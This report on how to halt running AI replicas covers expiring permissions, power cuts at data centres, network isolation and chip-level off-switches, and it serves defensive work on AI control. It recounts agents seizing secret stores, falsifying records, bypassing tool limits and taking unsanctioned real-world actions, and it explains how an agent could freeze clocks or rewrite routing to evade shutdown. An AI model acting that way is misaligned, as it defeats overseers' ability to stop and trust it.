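An intruder who takes control of the authoriser is a worse problem, because the intruder can keep renewing permissions after people have decided to stop. The agents in OpenAI's July incident obtained access to the company's services for storing secrets, and could also have obtained a signing key if one had been stored there. Having several key holders helps again here, provided that no single system holds enough of their keys to renew a permission.

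Some dependence on the authoriser is unavoidable, because the mechanism works only if every replica needs something that people can withhold. A backup authoriser that anyone could easily bring online would reduce wrongful stops, but it would also give an intruder another way to keep the model running.

### Who controls the clock

The other serious objection is that whoever controls a replica's clock or permission check can decide whether it stops. Gray and Cheriton considered accidental clock faults. A workstation with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server, whereas a fast clock only causes extra renewals. They thought such faults were much rarer than crashes, and they assumed that clock error had a known limit.

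That assumption fails if an agent has administrator rights on the server. The agent could delete the check, or freeze the clock so that the permission never expires and the bound on stop time no longer holds. A check that runs on the same machine as the replica depends on the replica's cooperation, so it protects mainly against accidents.

The clock and the permission check belong on hardware that the replica's server cannot alter. Many servers already have a hardware watchdog, a timer circuit that resets the machine unless software keeps restarting the countdown. Red Hat recommends waiting for twice the watchdog's time limit before assuming that it has reset an unresponsive machine. An ordinary watchdog would not be enough, because an agent in control of the server could keep restarting the countdown. A separate controller could instead keep its own time, verify the signature on each permission,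 reject reused permissions, and cut the server's power when the latest valid one expires.

Parts of this arrangement exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Sentry, an Nvidia hardware design that monitors agents from a system separate from the computer they run on. Nvidia says it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. Sentry has the kind of separation this arrangement needs, although quarantine would contain the agent without halting the replica it calls.

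Other machines can also check permissions. In Chubby, a program can attach a description of its current lock to each request, and the receiving server should reject the request if the lock is out of date. Routers and databases could likewise refuse traffic from a replica whose permission has expired. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes that revoking an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of any sub-agents. These measures limit what a replica can do if it fails to stop, but its accelerators keep computing until something shuts them off.

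Expiring permission stops only the replicas that check for it. Someone who has copied the weights can run them with software that omits the check, and the authoriser will not know. Building checks into the chips and using decryption keys that expire can make this harder. If the operator knows where the servers are, the separate controller needs only a switch that reliably cuts their power.

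## Cutting the power to a data centre

An accelerator stops within a fraction of a second of losing its electricity. Disconnecting a data centre from the grid seldom stops the accelerators inside, because engineers design data centres to keep running when a supply fails. Whether a power cut halts the replicas therefore depends on where the cut is made.

### From the transmission line to the accelerator

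A large data centre draws its electricity from high-voltage transmission lines, such as the 230-kilovolt (kV) lines of northern Virginia. A substation lowers the voltage. Switchgear, a bank of heavy circuit breakers, then divides the supply among the site's halls. The current next passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which pairs batteries with fast electronic switches. Distribution panels carry it to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power-supply units in the racks convert it to the low-voltage direct current that accelerators need. Diesel generators usually connect at the switchgear, ahead of the UPS.

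Opening one transmission line may have no effect, since large sites often have several. Opening the main breakers at the site's substation cuts off the grid supply, and the UPS takes over. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for Amazon's data centres, describes what happens next in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A switch operates within a fraction of a mains cycle (a full cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second in America), the batteries pick up the load, and the generators receive a signal to start, while the servers keep computing.

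The batteries may be in one place or spread across the racks. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes central units of 2–5 megawatts (MW) and rack-mounted units of 3–4 kilowatts. A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which supplies the servers until a diesel engine starts. Ignoring spares, a hall that draws 100 MW would need 20 to 50 central units or at least 25,000 rack-mounted ones. Opening a breaker between a central UPS and the racks stops everything the breaker feeds almost at once, but servers with batteries in their racks would keep running until those batteries ran down.

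Many servers also take power from two separate feeds so that they keep running if one fails. Opening the breaker on only one feed therefore won't shut them down.

| Where someone opens the circuit | Who can usually do it | What takes over | Do the accelerators stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transmission line | Grid operator or utility | Other lines, or backup power | No |
| The site's main breakers | Utility or site staff | Batteries, then generators | Only when the fuel runs out |
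| The main breakers, with the generators locked out | Site staff | Batteries | Yes, usually within minutes |
| Both feeds between a central UPS and the racks | Site staff | Nothing, unless the racks have batteries | Yes, in under a second |
| One rack, including any batteries in it | A technician | Nothing | Yes, but only in that rack |

### The emergency power-off button

Many data halls have a covered red button near the exit, labelled "emergency power-off". It is for fires and electric shocks, when someone needs to be sure that no equipment in the room is live. Pressing it trips the breakers that feed the room, including those on the UPS output. The US National Electrical Code requires such a disconnect only in computer rooms wired under certain relaxed rules, so some halls do not have one.

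A utility disconnects a site upstream of its batteries and generators, so they take over as they would in any other outage. The emergency button opens the circuit downstream of them, so they cannot power the servers, which stay off until somebody resets the breakers.

This makes the button the nearest thing most data centres have to a physical off-switch for AI, although its designers had other purposes in mind. It cuts power to only one hall, and a large campus has many. It may leave batteries inside the racks connected unless someone has wired them into the same circuit. It often cuts the room's cooling as well. Operators also worry about people pressing it by accident, which justifies the cover but is also a common reason for not installing the button.

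### What happened in Virginia

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia pulled free of its fitting, and about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the account of PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. It was the largest such transfer that PJM has experienced.

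The line's protective equipment worked as designed. It isolated the fault within two or three cycles, then tried several times to put the line back into service, and the fault recurred each time. According to the local utility, Dominion, 2,970 MW of load left the grid during these attempts. With so much less power flowing, the voltage rose, and PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports that the high voltage led another 1,099 MW to leave. (Dominion's figures are preliminary, and the two waves add up to slightly more than PJM's total.)

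The American grid runs at 60 hertz (Hz), or 60 cycles a second. When demand suddenly falls, generators briefly produce more energy than customers use. The surplus makes the generators spin faster, which raises the frequency. In July it reached 60.092 Hz. PJM brought its imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in about nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

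The grid had lost 3,800 MW of demand, but the data centres' batteries and generators had taken over, so the data centres did not shut down. Savalia describes the event as thousands of small successes because each building's equipment worked as configured.

A smaller event on 10 July 2024 followed the same pattern. NERC found that a failed lightning arrester caused six faults on one line in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle.

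Most of that load, about 1,260 MW, disconnected from the grid at the third voltage dip and stayed off it for hours. Some data centres count disturbances and switch to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute, then stay on it until a person reconnects them to the grid. A shutdown needs a similar latch between the batteries and the servers, which would stay open until a person closes it.

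Both events also matter for checking that a site has stopped. A site on backup power may draw as little from the grid as one that has shut down. In Virginia, someone who looked only at the grid meters would have concluded that a large part of the industry had switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses unplugging a data centre from both its primary and its backup supply as a way for one country to show another that its chips are not training a model. Outsiders could check this by combining the site's power draw with knowledge of its on-site generation, and perhaps by using thermal imaging.

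An operator could also unplug only the AI chips or servers, and inspectors or cameras could confirm that they are unplugged. Scher and Thiergart give the example of chips stacked on a table instead of in racks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require hardware to be off wherever other checks could not give enough assurance about how it was being used. Inspectors or other approved methods would then have to verify continually that it stayed off.

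### Cutting five gigawatts at once

Suppose people did open the right breakers, and 5 gigawatts (GW) of accelerators stopped together. That amount is now plausible, as Malik (2026) reports in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that some planned AI campuses are more than five times the size of a one-gigawatt data centre. The effect on the grid is much the same whether servers stop or switch to batteries, so the Virginia events give a rough idea of what would happen.

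The simplest estimate assumes that frequency rises in proportion to the load lost. In 2024 the rise was 0.047 Hz for 1.5 GW, or 0.031 Hz per gigawatt. In 2026 it was 0.092 Hz for 3.8 GW, or 0.024 Hz per gigawatt. At these rates, losing 5 GW would raise the frequency by 0.12 to 0.16 Hz.

The estimate applies only to the Eastern Interconnection, the very large grid that includes Virginia. Texas has a separate, smaller grid, where each gigawatt of lost demand has more effect. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2025), reports a disturbance in West Texas that cut demand by about 1,560 MW, mostly from customers other than data centres, and raised the frequency to 60.235 Hz.

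| Event | Load lost | Peak frequency | Rise per gigawatt | Estimated peak after losing 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2024 | 1.5 GW | 60.047 Hz | 0.031 Hz | 60.16 Hz |
| Virginia, 2026 | 3.8 GW | 60.092 Hz | 0.024 Hz | 60.12 Hz |
| West Texas, 2022 | 1.56 GW | 60.235 Hz | 0.151 Hz | 60.75 Hz |

The Texas ratio is five or six times as high as those from Virginia, but it may not be a fluke. Brandon Owens, the founder of an energy-data company, lists earlier losses of 400–700 MW at a Texas industrial site that raised the frequency to as much as about 60.11 Hz. If the highest frequency came from the largest loss, the ratio was about 0.16 Hz per gigawatt.

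None of these estimates is very reliable. They assume a starting frequency of 60 Hz, although frequency always drifts a little. They don't account for how many generators were running or how quickly those generators could reduce their output. The load in Virginia also disconnected in stages. The Texas estimate is a linear extrapolation to a loss more than three times the largest in the data it is based on.

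A rise of 0.16 Hz would probably be tolerable on the eastern grid, but voltage is a more immediate concern. In 2024, voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off voltage-supporting equipment to lower it. In 2026, high voltage caused more data centres to disconnect from the grid. A deliberate cut of 5 GW in one district could cause neighbouring sites to disconnect too. This would not stop any replicas, because those sites would switch to backup power.

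Transmission lines can also overload. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* explains that when demand disappears on one side of a group of lines, the power those customers were using has to flow elsewhere, which can immediately push the flow across the lines over its limit. ERCOT has lowered some operating limits because of this risk. In its planning studies, ERCOT (2026) uses a preliminary limit of 3,200 MW of large load tripping at once, compared with the 2,600 MW threshold that ERCOT (2025) used in October. A sudden 5 GW cut in Texas would exceed both.

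Reducing the load in stages is therefore safer. In July PJM took about nine minutes to absorb 3,800 MW, or roughly 420 MW a minute. At that pace, removing 5 GW would take about 12 minutes. If the load were removed in ten steps of 500 MW, each step would raise the eastern grid's frequency by less than 0.02 Hz. Operators could correct the voltage between steps, and they would also have a warning, which they did not get in Virginia.

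Those 12 minutes count towards stop time. If a model may be copying itself between sites, people could start with the sites where it has the most access, or accept some risk to the grid and cut power faster. Batteries might let some sites avoid choosing between speed and grid stability. Malik describes batteries that smooth swings in AI power demand, and batteries with room to charge could absorb some of the surplus while generators reduce their output. The accelerators could then stop at once while the site's demand fell gradually, although few sites are likely to have enough batteries to do this at full load.

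Restoring the power needs the same care. NERC warns that large loads can cause trouble if they all come back together.

### Heat, damage and neighbours

Accelerators can overheat within minutes if they lose cooling while they are still working. Losing cooling is much less dangerous if they stop at the same moment, because they then produce almost no new heat. Most overheating accelerators will slow down and then switch themselves off, so cutting the cooling would eventually stop a hall, but this is slow and risks ruining the hardware. It is better to cut power to the accelerators first and leave the pumps and fans running to carry away the remaining heat.

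Rapid changes in power can damage other equipment. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and several described broken cranks on small gas engines that power data centres. One said turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks. Some batteries needed replacing after months or even weeks. Cracks and wear can lead to arc flashes, in which current jumps between conductors and may damage the chips.

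Repeated swings in power demand caused all of this damage, mostly during model training, when hundreds of thousands of chips speed up and slow down together. The damage is therefore weak evidence that a single emergency cut would break anything. But it is a reason not to test shutdowns by repeatedly cutting power to a whole campus at full load, particularly if the campus runs on its own turbines.

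Other customers are a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart point out that unplugging an entire data centre harms people outside it if the building also does important work unrelated to AI, and they recommend keeping the two apart. Further upstream, a cut affects more people. Dominion's two main clusters of data centres in northern Virginia have maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, and the company says that they process 70% of the world's internet traffic. Even if the true share is far smaller, nobody should switch off a whole cluster to stop one model. (What a stop costs the model's own customers is a separate matter.)

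### Sites that make their own electricity

Backup generators already weaken a utility's power to stop a site, and sites that generate most of their own electricity may remove it.

Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* gives current figures from two research firms. Cleanview counts 59 data centres with plans for their own power sources, such as gas turbines and fuel cells. Their combined capacity is about 90 GW. Occam Edge tracks 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity. These are mostly plans, and the energy investor Jigar Shah expects that many of them will not be built.

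If a site runs on gas, the pipeline's owner can cut off the supply, but that may not be enough to shut the site down. Axios describes a small off-grid data centre in Virginia that lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators instead. To stop a site like that from outside, somebody would have to cut off the gas and then wait for the diesel to run out, or prevent further deliveries.

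Ownership and supply can also change after a site opens. Colossus 1 initially ran on mobile gas turbines, without a grid connection. It now has a grid connection and sells computing power to Anthropic, according to Axios. A plan to stop a model therefore needs an up-to-date list of every power source at every site, and the name of someone who can shut each one off.

On-site generation makes less difference to staff inside the building, because a breaker between the batteries and the racks works the same way whether the electricity comes from a distant power plant or a turbine on site.

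### What grid operators can already order

Governments have recently given grid operators more authority over data centres. All of these powers are meant to protect the electricity supply to other customers, and none requires a data centre to stop its servers. It is unclear whether the US government has the authority to cut power to stop an AI.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* took effect on 20 June 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. It contains three relevant powers:

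- In a power emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all its other tools, it can have utilities require large customers with substantial backup generation either to run it or to reduce their load. This covers new or expanded connections above a threshold, normally 75 MW. A data centre that starts its generators has complied, and its replicas keep running.
- Utilities must be able to curtail customers that connect to the transmission grid after 31 December 2025, and must install any necessary equipment before connecting them. They may use it when they are already having to cut off customers to save the grid. Some critical industrial and gas facilities are exempt. Servers with working backup power would carry on. A site with too few generators would have to halt some servers, and its operator would presumably choose which.
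- ERCOT must create a service that pays large customers to reduce demand in emergencies. Participation is voluntary and comes with at least 24 hours' notice, which makes it useless for an urgent stop.

The equipment for curtailing new customers is the most useful of the three for shutdown, because it gives a utility a prepared way to cut the grid supply. Someone at the site would still have to shut off the batteries and generators.

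The federal order for PJM had an even narrower purpose. As a heatwave approached in June 2026, Bryson (2026) asked the US Department of Energy, in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, to let PJM direct backup generators at large sites to run as a last resort. Bryson defined large sites as those with a peak load of at least 50 MW, expected their backup power to come online within 15 minutes, and asked for confirmation that utilities could help "by disconnecting large loads from utility source powers".

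The Department of Energy agreed on 30 June and extended the permission on 3 July. Its *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) requires the generators to run when PJM calls on them, and exempts those that serve hospitals, emergency call centres, defence sites and similar facilities. The order is meant to keep data centres running on their own fuel so that homes can have the electricity the data centres would have used, and it does not tell any data centre to stop computing.

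PJM came close to using this power. On 2 July it warned large customers that they might have to switch to backup within 15 minutes, but Hanson (2026) reports in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* that it never gave the instruction. A later order, recorded on the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* page (2026), expired at 11:59 p.m. on 21 July. About eight hours later, 3,800 MW of load switched to backup without any request to do so.

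In November, NERC and PJM each sent the federal energy regulator proposed rules that aim to prevent a repeat (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's would require data centres and other computing sites of 50 MW or more to stay connected through routine disturbances. PJM already serves around 10 GW of such sites and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030 (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*). These rules would not prevent a deliberate shutdown. NERC's draft registration rules might help with one, because they would identify the companies that own and operate each large site.

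### Building a cut that works

Accelerators should have their own circuits, separate from cooling, network equipment, door locks and other customers' servers. Staff can then shut down an AI hall without losing the instruments they need to confirm that it has stopped. The decision is also easier, because the person at the breaker knows that cutting the power won't shut down another customer's servers, such as those holding a hospital's records. Separate circuits are much cheaper to install during construction than afterwards.

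The hall also needs a manual way to cut power downstream of the batteries, on both feeds. If the hall has 50 UPS units and one technician needs a minute to open the breakers on each, the job takes 50 minutes. A single hard-wired control that trips all the breakers takes less than a second. If the batteries are in the racks, the same control must also disconnect them. The breakers should stay open until somebody resets them by hand, so that the servers do not restart when the power returns.

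The separate controller that checks expiring permissions could operate these breakers. Engineers can fit a breaker with a coil that must stay energised to hold it closed, and the controller would power the coil only while the permission remained valid. The breaker would also open if the controller lost its own power. The drawback is that a faulty coil would also shut down the hall.

A generator lockout is a switch that prevents the generators from starting until someone releases it, usually with a key. It gives staff a second way to cut the power if the breakers downstream of the batteries fail. Staff lock out the generators and then open the main breakers, and the hall stops when the batteries run down. Without the lockout, the generators would start automatically and recharge the batteries. The lockout must also cover any turbines that normally supply the site. If someone leaves it on by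 mistake, the next ordinary outage will cause an unplanned shutdown.

All of these parts need regular tests, because a breaker that nobody has opened for years may stick. Before a hall starts serving customers, its operator can cut the power at full load, after telling the grid operator. Once the hall is in use, staff can test one row of racks at a time, after the control plane has moved requests elsewhere. They should check that meters at the racks read zero, that no generator restarts the row, and that the replicas stay off when power returns. They should also time the test from the moment somebody gives the order, because finding the person with the key may take half an hour, even though the breaker opens in a fraction of a second.

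## Disconnecting a data centre from the network

Cutting the power to servers destroys the evidence in their memory, including half-finished work that might show investigators what an agent was doing. Disconnecting the network leaves the machines on and puts no strain on the grid, but in most cases the model keeps running. A data centre usually has four networks, and the effect depends on which one someone disconnects.

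### The four networks

The accelerator links join the chips that share the work of one replica. The internal network joins the servers to each other, to storage and to the control plane. The outside links are the fibres that connect the site to the internet, cloud companies and other data centres. The management network lets staff control machines without relying on the machines' own software. Staff use it to reach the baseboard management controller, a small extra computer in most servers that can switch the server on or off.

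| Network someone cuts | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator links | Replicas whose chips exchange results over those links | Replicas that fit within the part still joined |
| Internal network | New requests, and loading weights from shared storage | Work inside a single server |
| Outside links | Contact with users and the outside world | All computing on the site |
| Management network | Remote control by staff | Everything the model does |

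Disconnecting the accelerator links is the only network cut that directly halts a replica. In a common arrangement for large models, the chips exchange results twice in every layer, so a model with 100 layers needs about 200 exchanges for each token it generates. Without the links, the calculation stalls almost at once. The stalled chips may keep checking for the missing results and drawing power until the software times out, so a power meter cannot reliably show whether the cut worked.

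The links between accelerators can be hard to reach. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, the weights need at least six accelerators. Servers with eight are common, so a whole replica of the model may fit inside one server and could keep running after the cables between servers are pulled. The links inside the server are part of its circuit boards, so nobody can unplug them.

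Disconnecting a row of racks from the internal network can increase the number of running replicas, unless someone first changes the control plane's instructions. In Kubernetes, a server that loses contact with the control plane keeps running its pods. After about five minutes, by default, the control plane starts replacements on other servers if they have spare accelerators.

The outside links matter most for containment, because without them agents on the site cannot attack other companies' systems or send the weights elsewhere.

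### Building the isolation

An ordinary router forwards traffic unless a rule forbids it. Under default-deny routing, a router forwards traffic only to destinations on an approved list, so an address that nobody thought about can't be reached. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default during a security drive that began in April 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

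The approved list should be short, because any exit can carry more than its designers intended. OpenAI's agents took over a service meant to supply software packages, and Claude has used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Having few exits also makes it easier to inspect outgoing data and to limit its amount to protect the weights.

For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic now asks its outside partners to allow only one outbound connection from the sandbox by default, to the API of the model under test, and to keep the API keys outside the sandbox. It asks them to verify this set-up before every evaluation. Before they start, they should also have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

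These rules are all software, so an agent with administrator rights on a router could rewrite them. A one-way link, or data diode, is harder to subvert. It is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel backwards. An outward link can carry logs to investigators without letting commands in, although a model might hide data in the logs. An inward link can deliver stop commands and permission renewals without letting anything out. Because the sender gets no acknowledgement, it usually has to repeat each message. A site that serves customers can't sit wholly behind a one-way link, because questions have to come in and answers have to go out.

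Staff can also pull the cables. Large sites often bring their fibres in at opposite ends of the building so that one accident cannot sever them all, and this also slows down anyone who wants to sever them on purpose. A faster method is to fit a relay, an electrically operated switch, to the power supply of the equipment that sends and receives light on each fibre. One control can then open all the relays together. If each relay needs current to stay closed, the site also disconnects itself when the control circuit fails. (Carriers could disconnect the site from their end, if somebody can compel them to.)

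Guillotine, a proposed design for containing AI models that might threaten humanity, includes physical disconnection as a backup. Its main barrier is a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and controls their access to hardware. Guillotine calls for engineers to develop the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage, so that a model cannot study the hypervisor and later subvert it. If that barrier fails, physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants and aircraft are meant to shut the model down temporarily or destroy it. Examples include electromechanically disconnecting network cables and flooding the data centre. Flooding could destroy the model but would be enormously expensive. Disconnecting cables would halt the model only if the disconnected cables included the links that its replicas need to compute.

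### One missed exit

Suppose a site has 20 network exits, and each has an independent 1% chance of staying open when staff disconnect the site, because a relay sticks or nobody knew the exit existed. The chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With four exits, it is about 4%. An unlisted exit might be a contractor's line to the cooling plant, a mobile modem on a generator or a technician's phone.

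Missing one external network connection does more damage than missing one power feed. If staff leave one of 20 equal power feeds on, about 5% of the servers keep running. But one external connection left in place gives a route to the outside to every server that can reach it across the internal network. The connection may be slow, but an agent needs very little bandwidth to send commands.

An open network connection can go unnoticed for months, as one did in Anthropic's security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the misconfigured connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Neither company knew the connection was open until July, although the earliest of the three incidents occurred in April.

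Anthropic then searched about 141,000 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of runs that had also been online, so the January incident came to light only in August. The company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar severity.

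These were sandboxes, which are much smaller than data centres and set up far more often, so the rate of error may not apply to data centres. The cause probably does, because people trusted a wrong description of the network. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. For a whole site, a sensible check is to try to reach outside addresses from many servers immediately after the cut. Any successful connection proves that an exit is open, but one may still be open even if every attempt fails.

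### A separate network for staff

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. During routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that joins the company's data centres, a command meant to assess the backbone's availability disconnected it instead. Facebook said an internal audit system should have blocked the command but had a bug, according to Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started*.

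The fault then spread to the servers that translate Facebook's website names into numerical addresses. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week* criticises the tight coupling between these servers' connection to the data centres and the announcements that the rest of the internet uses to reach the servers. When the servers lost contact with the data centres, they withdrew the announcements, a form of failing closed that made Facebook unreachable.

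The engineers who had to repair the network also depended on it. Facebook (2021) said in its first statement that the underlying cause had affected many of its internal tools, making it harder to diagnose and fix the problem quickly. In *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk for Meta, Facebook's parent company, Richard (2022) also describes the outage's effect on tools that staff used every day. ThousandEyes lists the lack of "out-of-band" access, a management connection separate from the network it manages, among the problems that hampered recovery.

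The outage is evidence that one command can disconnect many data centres at once. It also suggests that reconnecting them may take hours. Reconnecting is easy only if staff can still reach the controls.

Facebook's problem would be worse for an AI operator. If the management network runs over the same links as customers' traffic, cutting those links leaves the model running and staff unable to halt it remotely. An agent that can reach the management controllers from the production network could also switch servers back on after staff have switched them off.

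The management network needs its own switches, cables, user accounts, address lookup system and backup power. Some management controllers share a network socket with the server they control, which saves cabling but means that unplugging the server also cuts off its controller. If staff need remote access, the management network also needs its own line out of the building, which the operator has to protect like any other. The operator could restrict that line to a few fixed commands, such as "power off" and "report status", or leave it unplugged and keep someone on site who can use the management network.

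### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

Anthropic used a milder form of isolation in October 2026, when it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. The company planned to keep access off until it had confirmed that its new monitoring reliably caught unwanted behaviour. The new tools had already blocked every case the company described, so Anthropic was requiring more than success on known examples before it restored access.

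Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and accessing data that should have required a token or a fee. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed over the summer.

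The suspension covered evaluations, so customers could still use Claude, and tests that need no internet could presumably continue. It probably most affected tests in which Anthropic deliberately turns on internet access to grade Claude on real-world tasks. Some of these tests can use imitation websites instead, but those are less realistic.

In July, Anthropic had responded more broadly, stopping all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs of unintended internet access. It also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Disconnecting the October tests removed the specific danger without stopping all the work.

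The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Before the change, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Both organisations disconnected only tests. A company would find it much harder to disconnect a site that serves paying customers, because they would lose service during the isolation just as they would in a power cut.

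### Isolation or a power cut

| Measure | Cutting the outside links | Cutting power between the batteries and the racks |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Zero by itself, though it can prevent copies from leaving | Every replica on those circuits, if the racks have no batteries |
| Stop time | None, unless permissions expire | Under a second once the breakers open |
| Reliability | One open exit can defeat it | One live feed leaves some servers running |
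| Cost | Lost service, but replicas stay loaded | Lost service, lost memory, reloading and possible trouble on the grid |

Expiring permissions improve the reach and stop time of isolation, because a disconnected site gets no renewals. With the hourly permissions in the earlier example, an operator who suspects a model can cut the outside links immediately. The replicas that check their permission will then halt within about 71 minutes, without anyone cutting the power.

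Expiring permissions are inconvenient if investigators want to watch the replicas run. Investigators could supply renewals through the management network or an inward one-way link, but someone would have to build that route beforehand and protect it from intruders. Without it, they must copy whatever they need from memory before the permissions expire.

Isolation also preserves evidence only if nobody on the site alters it. Agents falsified records during OpenAI's tests. They could do the same on a disconnected server, and they would have more time to do it than if the power were cut. Sending logs continuously to a machine that the agents can't reach protects the records made before the disconnection. If agents may be destroying evidence or damaging equipment inside the site, cutting the power is probably better, even though it erases the data in memory.

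In less urgent cases, isolation is a good first step because it is easy to undo if it proves mistaken. Reconnecting still needs care, because many programs keep retrying when they lose a connection, and an agent's queued messages could go out within seconds of the network coming back. Staff should first halt the agents' software and clear those messages, then restore the outside connections one at a time.

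## Off-switches built into AI chips

People can cut the power or the cables only if they know which building the accelerators are in, and they may not know if thieves have copied the model and are running it elsewhere. Some engineers have therefore proposed putting an off-switch inside each chip, so that it goes wherever the chip goes.

### Four mechanisms called kill switches

People use "kill switch" for at least four mechanisms, and only two of them are meant to halt a chip.

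Remote disabling is the simplest kind of off-switch. The chip's maker or a government sends a signal, and the chip halts. This fails if the signal doesn't arrive. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) notes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

Offline licensing builds expiring permission into the chip, so no signal is needed to shut it down. The chip performs a licensed amount of computation, then halts until its owner supplies another licence. The licence is a small file, so someone can carry it to a chip that has no network connection.

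Location verification lets an outsider check roughly where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond of the challenge being sent, the chip is at most 100 km away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but making it seem nearer requires a faster route than the ordinary internet. Location verification does not halt the chip unless a separate rule disables it in forbidden places.

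Limits on linking restrict how many chips can work together. The maker can sell chips in fixed sets, with fast communication only between chips in the same set, or give each chip an adjustable cap that only an authorised body can raise. These limits are meant to prevent people from assembling huge clusters for training while leaving smaller jobs alone. Serving a model is usually a smaller job. For example, a replica that needs eight accelerators fits under a cap of 64. Lowering the cap to one would stall any replica that spans several chips, much as disconnecting the accelerator links does, but O'Gara and colleagues discuss caps as a control on training.

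| Mechanism | Does it stop a running replica? | Does it work on an offline chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote disabling | Yes, if the signal arrives | No |
| Offline licensing | Yes, once the allowance runs out | Yes |
| Location verification | No | No |
| Limits on linking | Only a replica that needs more chips than the limit allows | A fixed limit does, but a new limit has to reach the chip |

Offline licensing is the only one of the four that can halt a replica on a chip nobody can find or contact.

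### Licences in firmware

In January 2024, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, each published a report proposing offline licensing for AI chips. A later paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), describes the simplest version that could be applied to chips already in use. It requires changing only the firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions.

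Each licence names one chip, carries its own serial number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. A regulator signs it with a private key. The chip then does the following:

1. At start-up, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence with the right chip identity, a serial number higher than any it has used, a sensible allowance and a valid signature from the regulator.
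3. It records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computing until it gets one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a modern accelerator, the licence lasts just under seven days.

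Chips may take much longer than seven days to stop, because Petrie suggests storing several licences on each one to avoid needless interruptions. A chip that has just started one week-long licence and holds two more can run for three weeks after the regulator stops issuing them. An owner who expected a halt could also hoard licences. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licences only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

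A shortage of secure memory may also force licences to be long. The chip has to record used licences in memory its owner cannot alter, and Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If each licence uses up one bit and a chip has 100 to spare, a chip that should last five years needs licences of about 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could request a new licence at every start-up and include random data in the request so that an old reply won't work. This needs no permanent record, but it makes the system more complicated.

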